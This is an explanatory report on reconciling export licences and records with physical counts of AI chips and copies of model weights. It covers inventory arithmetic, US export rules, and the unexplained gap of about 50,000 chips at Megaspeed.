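# Reconciling licensed users with physical inventories of AI chips and stored model weights

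## Licences, users, physical units and copies: what can be compared

Inventory reconciliation compares the stock an organisation should hold, according to its records, with the stock found on inspection. Warehouses do this for spare parts, and nuclear inspectors do it for uranium. In AI governance, the stock consists of AI chips and model weights, and the comparison also includes the permissions that governments and developers have granted. Those permissions name people and organisations, but they do not establish that a chip is still in the building where the exporter delivered it, or that a file has stayed on the machine where its recipient first saved it.

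An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. It usually sits with others in a server, and a large data centre holds thousands of servers. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer stores them as files, and anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model. A licensed user is any person or organisation that a government or a developer has authorised to hold or use particular chips or weights.

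### Users are not units

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on AI chips, and applicants for its licences list quantities and end users. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from small resellers, which buy from a handful of large distributors. The records can stop matching the goods at any handover.

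The developer that trained a model ordinarily decides who may use it and who may hold its weights. It may publish the weight files, give them to approved licensees under a contract, or keep them and let customers send questions to the model on the developer's own machines. In the last case, the customer is an authorised user but has no copy of the weights to count.

The number of licensed users gives little idea of the number of units. One licensee may own ten thousand chips, while another may own none and rent time on someone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent time on them. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, may have many customers taking turns on one chip or running work on separate slices of it. A licensee who receives one set of weights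 may put a copy on every server that runs the model, plus a few in backup storage.

Records can count the same chips in different units. A server commonly holds eight AI chips, so an invoice for 125 servers and a licence for 1,000 chips can describe the same shipment. A 2002 guide to physical counts from GAO, the US congressional audit office, warns that a counter who faces a box of 20 items and knows that the record shows 1 may well write down 1. The guide is based on twelve sites of seven companies with a good record in inventory control. At ten of those sites, the counters did not see the recorded quantity until they had finished counting.

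### Matching in both directions

Reconciliation means matching the authorisations, the records and the things found, and explaining each difference. The inspector has to work in both directions, looking for each chip shipped under an authorisation and then checking that each chip in the racks has an authorisation that covers it. The first check finds missing chips but not extra ones, because nobody looks for a chip that is on no list. The second finds the extra chips, but it cannot show that a chip is missing because it starts only from those present. Nine of the twelve sites that GAO visited added the second kind of check to their ordinary counts, picking items off the shelves and tracing them back to the system.

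An authorisation often sets a maximum quantity. If a licence permits 1,200 chips and the exporter has shipped 1,000, the other 200 are unused permission, and an inspector has no reason to look for them. The comparison has to start from what was delivered, which requires someone to keep a current list. Avellar and Grunewald note that the quantities in BIS's licence and export files are running totals of past shipments and do not show what is on site today.

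Nuclear safeguards supply the most developed version of the bookkeeping. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the comparison suits advanced chips because they are physical, scarce, expensive and made by very few companies, and he proposes a registry that would follow each one from fabrication to destruction. The nuclear rules do not cover chips, but their arithmetic carries over:

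**opening stock + receipts − transfers out − returns − disposals = book inventory**

**book inventory − physical inventory = discrepancy**

Book inventory is what should be there according to the records, and physical inventory is what people find when they locate and identify the units. For nuclear material, *§ 74.4 Definitions* in the US Code of Federal Regulations gives the difference between the two as ID = BI + A − R − EI, where ID is the inventory difference, BI the beginning inventory, A the additions, R the removals and EI the ending inventory established by the physical count. A positive result means that something is missing, and a negative result means that the count found more than the records show.

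How large a difference should cause alarm depends on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2022 safeguards glossary separates places that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid, from places that handle it as discrete items. In bulk plants some difference is normal, because every weighing has an error. Where inspectors count items, the difference should be zero, and anything else indicates a problem to investigate. Chips are discrete items, so the same standard should apply to them. Commercial warehouses often tolerate larger differences, and some of the sites in GAO's guide investigated a quantity difference only when it passed 3 or 5 per cent.

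### A worked example

A hypothetical data centre opens with no stock. It receives 1,000 chips, sends 5 away for repair, gets 3 replacements back and moves 40 to another approved site.

| Entry | Change | Book inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Received from the exporter | +1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent for repair | −5 | 995 |
| Replacements received | +3 | 998 |
| Moved to another approved site | −40 | 958 |

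Five repairs a year is realistic. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in which about 0.45 per cent, or four to five in every thousand, needed physical replacement each year.

A team now counts the racks and finds 946 chips, a discrepancy of 958 − 946 = 12. The team then finds 8 more chips from the same stock in the spare-parts store, which brings the physical inventory to 954 and leaves 4 unexplained. Under a 5 per cent tolerance, nobody would ask about those 4, or about any shortfall up to 47. Other companies in GAO's guide set their tolerance in dollars, at $100 or $1,000, and a single missing chip would exceed either.

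The repairer has returned 3 chips for the 5 it was sent. Someone should confirm where the outstanding 2 are, even though they are off this site's books. The other approved site should have logged 40 arrivals. If it logged 44, the four missing chips are probably there and a clerk here wrote down the wrong number. The IAEA records this comparison separately as the shipper/receiver difference, which is the quantity the sender declares minus the quantity the receiver measures.

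The second site also creates an opportunity to cheat. If inspectors visit one building on Monday and the other on Thursday, a few chips moved in between can appear in both counts. Nuclear inspectors call this "borrowing", and the IAEA counters it by inspecting both facilities at once or within a short time of each other.

If nobody ever finds the four missing chips, the site will eventually correct its books to 954. This is proper practice. Under US nuclear rules, the reconciled count becomes the beginning inventory for the next period. But next year's count of 954 will then match the books, and the discrepancy will no longer appear, so it is worth keeping a running total of past discrepancies beside the current one. The IAEA calls this total cumulative material unaccounted for.

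### When the totals agree

A discrepancy of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Write B for the set of serial numbers on the books and P for the set that the counters read off the chips. Then

**|B| − |P| = (listed chips that nobody found) − (found chips that nobody listed)**

The difference in totals is a net figure. If one listed chip is missing and an unlisted chip is in its slot, the two differences cancel and the totals agree. Companies in GAO's guide measured their stock adjustments both net and gross, with the gross figure adding up the differences regardless of sign. In this example, the net figure is 0 and the gross figure is 2.

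This can happen through an innocent mistake. In the hypothetical data centre, a clerk who records the repairs as "five out, three back, so minus two" might delete just two serial numbers from the register. The total of 958 is correct, but the register still lists three chips that have left the building and omits the three replacements in the racks. The error shows up only when someone compares the serial numbers one by one, and the repairer's paperwork then explains it.

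It can also happen on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald describe serial-number swapping, in which someone moves the identifier from one chip to another, and the use of replicas that carry the right numbers. US prosecutors allege a replica scheme, using dummy servers, in a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. Comparing serial numbers also fails to detect a good forgery, because every number on the list matches a sticker on the floor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming with attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity cryptographically. The 8 chips in the spare-parts store could not do this until someone installed them.

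### What a discrepancy can mean

A discrepancy is an unexplained difference between records and findings, and does not by itself prove wrongdoing. In the IAEA's usage, inspectors first look for an innocent cause, and may conclude that declared material is missing without explanation only if they find none. For chips, the possible causes fall into seven categories.

| Cause | What has happened | What the counters see | Where to look |
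|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A chip was in transit during the count, or a clerk had not yet entered its movement | A chip missing or surplus, often for only a few days | Shipping and receiving papers from around the date of the count |
| Wrong location | The chip is in a store, on a loading dock or at a sister site | A shortage in one place and a surplus in another | A search of every place the operator controls |
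| Repair and replacement | A faulty chip left and a different one came back | An old number missing and a new one unlisted | The repairer's records |
| Recording error | Someone entered a wrong quantity, serial number or unit | A mismatch although nothing has moved | Original delivery documents and a recount |
| False identity | Someone has put a chip's identifier on another chip or on a dummy | Possibly no mismatch at all | Physical examination and attestation |
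| Loss | An accident, a theft or unrecorded scrapping has removed the chip | A number that turns up nowhere | Incident and disposal records |
| Diversion | Someone has transferred the chip to a user, place or use that nobody authorised | A missing number, a false identity, or no mismatch | Evidence from outside the site |

These categories overlap. A false identity is usually used to hide a diversion, and theft could count as either loss or diversion (the IAEA's accounting code for "other loss" covers both accidents and thefts). Diversion to an unauthorised use may not change the inventory at all, because the wrong party can run its work on the chips over a network while they stay in their racks.

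Timing is the easiest cause of discrepancies to remove through careful planning. Accountants use "cutoff" to mean freezing or tracing movements around a count so that nobody misses a unit or counts it twice. All four GAO sites that counted their whole stock at once shut down warehouse operations to do so. A data centre that sells computing power around the clock will not want to shut down, but it can stop equipment movements in the racks being counted for a day. The sites that counted a portion at a time did the same for the items on each day's list.

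Speed also matters, because the causes of a discrepancy get harder to establish over time. Most of the companies finished their research on the day of the count or the day after. One provision of the Code of Federal Regulations gives nuclear licensees longer. It requires a physical inventory at least every nine months and allows 60 days from the start of each inventory to calculate the difference, reconcile and adjust the books, and investigate and report.

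Warehouse methods are of limited use here because they protect an owner against careless or dishonest staff. The companies that GAO visited reported no significant trouble with fraud or theft. Those that used error codes had 22 on average, mainly to track mistakes so that managers could fix the process behind them. An export-control inspector may face an owner who is hiding something and who also keeps the register, employs the counters and holds the keys to the building. False identity and diversion therefore deserve more weight in that setting than a stock controller would give them.

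### Copies do not leave a gap

All of this arithmetic works because moving a chip leaves the sender with one fewer and the receiver with one more. The total stays the same, so a count can detect an unrecorded removal. New chips come only from a few factories, so an accountant can reliably start the record of receipts there.

Sending someone model weights, unlike sending them a chip, creates another copy and leaves the original in place. Suppose a developer's books list eight copies, six on its own servers and one with each of two licensees, and inspectors find all eight. An employee of one licensee then copies the files to a private drive. When the inspectors search again, they find the same eight copies, and the discrepancy is still zero. The identity still balances because the new copy was never entered on either side, so a complete count of known copies cannot show that no other copy exists.

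The checks that support a physical count also fail for weights. Comparing the shipper's and receiver's records can reveal that a chip went missing in transit, but not that someone copied a weights file, because the file still arrives complete. Weights also have no real equivalent of serial numbers. A developer can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that a copy is genuine, but every exact copy has the same checksum, so it cannot distinguish the authorised copy from a stolen one. Nor is deleting a file equivalent to returning a chip, because other copies can remain in circulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people can keep copying and resharing a research paper at almost no cost after its host has taken down the original, and the same is true of weights.

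It is still useful to search for stored copies and check them against the records. A copy found in a place that no authorisation covers is solid evidence of a breach, even if the records were in order. An inventory of weights can therefore prove that an unauthorised copy exists, but not that there are none.

Some engineers would rather change how weights are stored and run than improve how copies are counted. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) surveys ways of tying weights to hardware. In one approach, a stray copy is useless without an authorised chip, so licences can be reconciled with chips instead of copies. In the most extreme approach, the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the transistors of a dedicated chip, with one model per chip, so counting those chips also counts those copies. The manufacturer still needs the weights in some other form to design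 the chip. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) covers models that many parties train and run together, and aims to ensure that no participant can ever assemble the full set of weights. According to the paper, participants can take whatever they receive unprotected and use it outside the system, so a single participant with the whole model is enough to end the group's control over who may use it.

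## What US licence files and validated data centres record

Records for a chip begin when it is received, and for a chip from the United States the earliest evidence is export paperwork. If the hypothetical data centre in the worked example is in Malaysia, has a local owner, and buys its 1,000 chips in 125 servers from a US server builder, the sale has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The change came from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments.

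### From the order to the receiving dock

The buyer sends a purchase order and signs a statement of who will use the chips and for what. The server builder applies to BIS, which grants a licence for up to 1,200 chips. Before the servers leave, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details in the government's Automated Export System and receives a transaction number as proof. The carrier issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading if the goods go by sea. Someone at the destination signs for the crates and logs them.

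| Document | User | Quantity | Place | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buyer, who may be a reseller | Ordered | Delivery address | Seller and buyer |
| End-user statement | The intended user, on the customer's own word | Sometimes the size of the order | Intended site | Exporter, and BIS if it goes in with the application |
| Licence | The parties BIS has approved | The maximum allowed | Approved destination | BIS and exporter |
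| Electronic export filing | Exporter and consignee (the party receiving the goods) | Shipped | Declared destination | Exporter and US government |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Shipper and consignee | Contents of the shipment, often in crates | Where the carrier delivers | Carrier, shipper and consignee |
| Receiving record | Whoever took delivery | Arrived | The dock or warehouse | The receiver |

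No single party holds all six records. BIS has the licence file, and it shares access to the export filings with the Census Bureau and the customs service. The receiving record, the only one made after the chips reached the building, belongs to the foreign company that BIS would be checking. That record shows only that the chips were at the dock on a given day, and none of the six shows which rack a chip went into.

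BIS has fewer records of shipments to most of the world. Before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 40 countries needed a licence, as did shipments anywhere to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other restricted countries. The new rule raises the number of countries to about 45. A German company buying the same servers for its own use would ordinarily need no licence, so BIS would have no application and its main record would be the export filing. That filing includes a code for the permission the exporter is relying on. A government bulletin, *New BIS License Types*, announced two such codes for validated data centres.

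Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor pick a random sample of chips and trace each one through every document. The reviewer would first compare the parties, quantities and destinations with the authorisation, and then match the shipment against carrier tracking data, the waybill and the receiving log. In the Malaysian case, a waybill for 125 servers and a receiving log for 124 would mean that one server, with its eight chips, went missing in transit or that a clerk miscounted. BIS already has the authority to conduct such reviews, though Avellar and Grunewald could not tell how systematically it does so. They rate the method as having low effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies, and they expect it to work mainly against unsophisticated offenders.

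### Shipments and stock

Even if every document is truthful, the running shipment totals in Washington give the wrong number of chips for the data centre. The worked example ended with 954 chips on site. If the repairer was in the United States, its 3 replacements were also exports, which brings the shipment total to 1,003. The difference of 49 consists of 5 chips sent for repair, 40 moved to another approved site and 4 that nobody could explain. The 40 crossed no border, so nobody made an export filing for them. An official with only the export total could not distinguish the 4 unexplained chips from the other 45.

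The data centre's own inventory log would separate them. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that inventory logs are not among the records companies must keep under the general record-keeping rule for exports, section 762.2(a) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A well-run operator will keep a log anyway, for insurance and maintenance, but an operator that has no log, or has not updated it since the servers arrived, has not broken that rule.

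This matters most for inspections, which need a current list to check against. Avellar and Grunewald propose an inspection procedure in which the company would supply the list of serial numbers before the visit. They suggest that BIS widen the record-keeping rule to cover inventories. They also propose a central registry of chips and owners, so that the list would no longer come from the company.

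### Who answers for a chip after resale

Each resale moves the records further from the company that dealt with BIS. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current rules, Nvidia or a server builder is responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. The term has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. A seller must ask questions when it sees a warning sign, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's stated needs or a configuration unsuited to the declared location. A company also cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately staying ignorant, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use.

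The reseller is itself liable, even if it is a foreign firm that has never dealt with the US government, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can impose civil penalties on the reseller on its own authority. A criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then an extradition.

If the Malaysian owner quietly sold 40 chips to a local reseller, it might be breaking US law, but only the two companies' own books would show the sale. US officials would need the companies' consent or the Malaysian government's help to see those books. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are practical mainly for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. That leaves out the resale market, where the chain of sales is longest.

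The November 2026 rule extends liability beyond the original sale. One of its controls concerns data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. It covers later transfers and changes of use, whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter shipping without a licence must warn the recipient that such a change will need BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

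These records should make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. But they cover the data centre's customers, so an exporter could have a complete set of records without knowing how many of its chips were still in the building.

### What validated data centres had to report

For a time, BIS did ask some companies for records of their stock, through its programme for validated end users. A validated end user is a company that the US government has vetted in advance, so that exporters can ship to it under one general authorisation instead of applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this arrangement to data centres on 2 October 2024. The operator would give up some privacy in return for quicker deliveries.

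A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on each applicant. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* required a unanimous vote to admit an applicant but only a majority to remove one. The host government might also have to give assurances, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The committee could consider whether BIS officials should visit the site before approval. Under BIS's list of application requirements, the applicant had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials.

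Under the original terms, the operator reported to BIS twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the reports included the current inventory of eligible items received, the dates of receipt and who received them. Companies that re-exported chips to a validated data centre from a third country also had to file twice a year, giving the recipient's name and address, any intermediate consignees, and the quantity, value and export classification of the goods. BIS would therefore have had both the sender's and the receiver's figures for the same shipments, which the IAEA's shipper/receiver comparison requires.

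In January 2025 the US government rewrote the terms for validated data centres in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some model weights. Operators could seek "universal" status, covering data centres in many countries, or "national" status, covering one country. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required a complete accounting of chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August, covering the operator and all its parent and subsidiary companies.

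| What the operator had to report | Its place in the bookkeeping |
|---|---|
| Quantities and types of chips purchased | Orders, which become receipts on delivery |
| Chips approved for export to facilities in each country | Permission |
| Chips re-exported or transferred, with destinations and recipients | Movements between sites and owners |
| Chips installed in data centres | Stock in the racks |
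| Total computing power, including chips transferred but not yet installed | Stock in the racks and in storage |
| Attrition through loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale | Removals |

These items include most of the terms of the book-inventory equation. The 8 chips in the spare-parts store would have counted as chips not yet installed, and the 5 that failed as attrition. With two successive reports, an official could have adjusted February's stock for the reported movements and compared the result with August's stock.

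The design still had weaknesses. The fields cover quantities and types but not serial numbers, so one chip could replace another of the same type without changing the report. The operator compiled the figures itself. Read literally, the supplement also limited the count of installed chips to a short list of closely allied countries and covered less trusted destinations only in the breakdown of total computing power. That breakdown is a poor substitute for a count, because one powerful chip can equal several weaker ones.

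BIS wanted figures for computing power because the same document limited where operators could put it. It measured this power as total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its calculations. An operator based in one of the listed allied countries could place up to 25 per cent of its total outside those countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. A US operator with universal status had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Applying these caps requires an accurate total for the whole fleet, which helps to explain why the accounting had to cover parents and subsidiaries.

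Other clauses dealt with custody of the chips between reports. Operators had to count deliveries on arrival, keep an unbroken chain of custody in transit and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. Those with universal status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that authorisation. All operators had to dispose of old chips verifiably, keep their records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of their records or buildings.

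It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the programme. An approval would have added the operator to BIS's published list of validated end users, along with the items and destinations covered. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and with it the January revision. The November 2026 rule then removed the data centre authorisation, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before that rule and could still cite the inventory logs as an existing requirement. A narrower form of pre-approval remains in an exception for transactions in the United Arab Emirates that involve only certain approved entities.

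A new reporting duty may supply some of the missing information. Shipments to the five newly added countries need no licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the shipments are reported. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a monthly duty on recipients, while Morrison Foerster assign the reporting to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. This matters for reconciliation because a recipient can report what it has, whereas an exporter ordinarily knows only what it sent. Monthly reports from exporters would add another running total of shipments to those BIS already holds.

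### Chips licensed for China

US officials worry most about China, and licences for exports there carry the most detailed conditions. On 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. The change covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Re-exports from third countries, and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, still faced a presumption of denial.

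The main condition on quantity is a ratio. The applicant must report how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also show that the aggregate processing performance exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the US figure, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. For a single model the performance score cancels out and the test becomes

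**units exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × units shipped for use in the United States**

If US customers have received 400,000 chips, China and Macau may receive up to 200,000. Both figures are cumulative shipments, so a chip still counts as exported to China after it burns out in Shanghai or someone smuggles it out of the country. The rule includes no method for dividing the allowance among companies selling the same chip. Either each company would need to know what the others had shipped, or BIS would have to keep the tally.

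The applicant must list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS receives this list of users, who may use the chips without holding them, before any chips are exported. The applicant must also obtain the recipient's description of how it screens customers, describe the site's physical security, and confirm that no military or other prohibited user will get remote access.

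Most verification also happens before export. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there and certify that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a representative sample from each batch, and it must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The certificate guards against an exporter sending a more powerful chip under the name of a permitted one, but it cannot show where the chips are later. BIS undertakes to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the application by any method it chooses, which could include a visit. The rule sets no schedule of counts after delivery and requires no inventory report from the recipient, though BIS could add such a duty to an individual licence.

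The November 2026 rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain these conditions, but BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the conditions themselves. The 50 per cent ratio and the laboratory test therefore appear to stand, though an exporter would want to check the amended text before relying on them.

### Licences for weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first attempt to put model weights on the US control list. It created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best published one, even above the threshold. A licence exception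 also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send their closed weights anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. Most of the leading US developers' ordinary transfers would therefore have produced no licence application, and so no licence file to reconcile.

For validated data centres, the 2025 terms added rules on storage. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions. For a hypothetical file of one terabyte, the rate works out at

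**10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second**

This is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The clause addresses the theft of weights by limiting how fast data can leave, which suits weights because a thief can copy them without removing the original. The twice-yearly accounting covered only chips and did not require a count of model copies.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the head of BIS told his enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS had sent a rule to rescind parts of it for White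 House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The licence requirement in entry 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations through the summer of 2026, although officials had been told not to enforce it. The November rule deleted the entry.

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that AI companies should consider whether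 they need controls on their users' nationality. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The directive concerned who could use the models, so a perfect inventory of the weights would not have helped Anthropic comply with it.

Since November 2026, US export law has had no general licence requirement aimed at the weights of advanced models, although other parts of the regulations still restrict particular recipients and military or weapons uses. Under the January 2026 conditions for China, if the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must still verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the licensed chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence application, or without BIS's authorisation. This creates a list of permitted holders, but the conditions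 do not require anyone to tell BIS how many copies those holders make or where they store them.

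## Megaspeed: more chips imported than inspectors saw

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips, places them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents out the computing power. Its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, an arrangement US rules allowed. Formerly a gaming business called 7Road International, Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years. BIS did not yet require a licence for ordinary chip shipments to Malaysia, so there was no licence file to compare with the purchases. In December 2025 Bloomberg instead compared customs records with the chip count Nvidia had given US officials from its visits to Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's count was about 50,000 lower.

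By late November 2026, US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nobody has yet publicly explained the discrepancy of 50,000 chips.

### The two counts

*Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* gives Bloomberg's customs figures, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the total from Nvidia's visits. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays details of one large batch from a later Bloomberg report. The GB300 is a model in Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time.

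| Source of the count | Date | Chip type | Place | Items counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records compiled by Big Trade Data | 2023 to November 2025 | All Nvidia types, more than half Blackwell | Entering Malaysia and Indonesia | Megaspeed's imports | At least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion |
| Malaysian trade records | November 2025 | GB300 | Entering Malaysia | Megaspeed's imports | At least 17,544 chips, worth about $787 million |
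| Nvidia's site visits | By December 2025 | All types | Data centres | Megaspeed's servers and racks, converted into chips | About 86,000 chips |
| Nvidia's site visits | By December 2025 | Blackwell | Data centres | Chips seen | A few thousand |
| Nvidia's warehouse checks | By December 2025 | Not disclosed | Separate warehouses | Hardware in storage | Not disclosed |

The 50,000 is 136,000 minus 86,000. This calculation is cruder than the inventory identity because it uses receipts and a physical count, with no figures for transfers, returns or disposals.

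The reports also differ on what Nvidia's lower figure measured. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, describes servers and racks that Nvidia catalogued at the sites. Stanciuc says that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short. If Stanciuc's account is right, the gap is between two records of the chips Megaspeed received, and Nvidia's staff could have found every chip on their list while another 50,000 were missing from it. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". Nvidia could have been sincere in saying so, but the statement doesn't explain the gap.

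The list could plausibly be incomplete, because Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties* also notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once a manufacturer has built them into servers.

The Blackwell figures are also hard to reconcile. Thairath Online takes "more than half" to refer to the number of chips, which would mean Megaspeed imported at least 68,000 Blackwells and at most 68,000 older chips. But if Nvidia counted 86,000 chips and only a few thousand were Blackwells, it saw roughly 80,000 older chips, about 12,000 more than Megaspeed would have imported.

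The numbers fit better if "more than half" refers to money. The November batch cost about $45,000 a chip, so $2.3 billion would buy about 51,000 Blackwells at that price. That leaves 85,000 older chips, and adding the few thousand Blackwells that Nvidia saw brings the total close to 86,000. On this reading, nearly all the missing chips are Blackwells. This estimate relies on rounded figures and a single price, but Epoch AI similarly assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips are B200s, another Blackwell model.

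### Where the chips could be

Nvidia says the missing hardware was in storage. One of its officials told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the amount in storage matched the amount missing. In mid-December Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It did not define "substantially". If even 5 per cent of the 136,000 chips were unidentified, that would be 6,800 chips.

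In September 2024 a BIS official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in its original packaging, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in the Arabic-language article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. The visit supports Nvidia's explanation, since Megaspeed did keep hardware in boxes, but seeing boxes during an inspection is weak evidence that they will stay there.

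Megaspeed could have had an innocent reason to buy chips before it had anywhere to install them. It completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Diffusion Rule's permit system was due to begin. A company trying to beat that deadline might well take delivery before its racks and power supply were ready. But by December most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, and leaving such expensive chips in boxes would have meant losing rent on them every month.

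The November batch of 17,544 GB300s is easier to explain. Nvidia had announced the results of its checks by mid-November, while the customs total runs to the end of the month. If the total includes these chips and they arrived after Nvidia's visits, timing alone would explain about a third of the gap, leaving a gap of about 32,500 chips.

Double counting could reduce that number further. Bloomberg's total combined imports into two countries, so a server that landed in Malaysia and then went to Indonesia might appear twice. But this would explain the whole gap only if Bloomberg counted 50,000 chips twice, out of the 86,000 that Nvidia found. Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced US AI chips since July 2025, and its trade ministry has never issued one to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that rents data centre space there, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială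 Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Speedmatrix could not lawfully have sent chips to Indonesia after that date, though it could have earlier.

Two smaller errors could also inflate the customs total. Replacements for failed chips would be counted as new imports, but at the worked example's rate of 0.45 per cent a year, a fleet of 136,000 chips would need only about 600 replacements annually. Someone converting racks into chips could also count general-purpose processors by mistake. A full GB300 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and 36 general-purpose Grace processors, so counting all 108 would overstate the number of AI chips by half.

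Trade databases can also miss shipments. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used a different database, ImportGenius, and put purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary at nearly $2 billion, less than half of Bloomberg's figure for the whole company. Bloomberg gave its total as a minimum, so the true gap could be larger than 50,000 chips.

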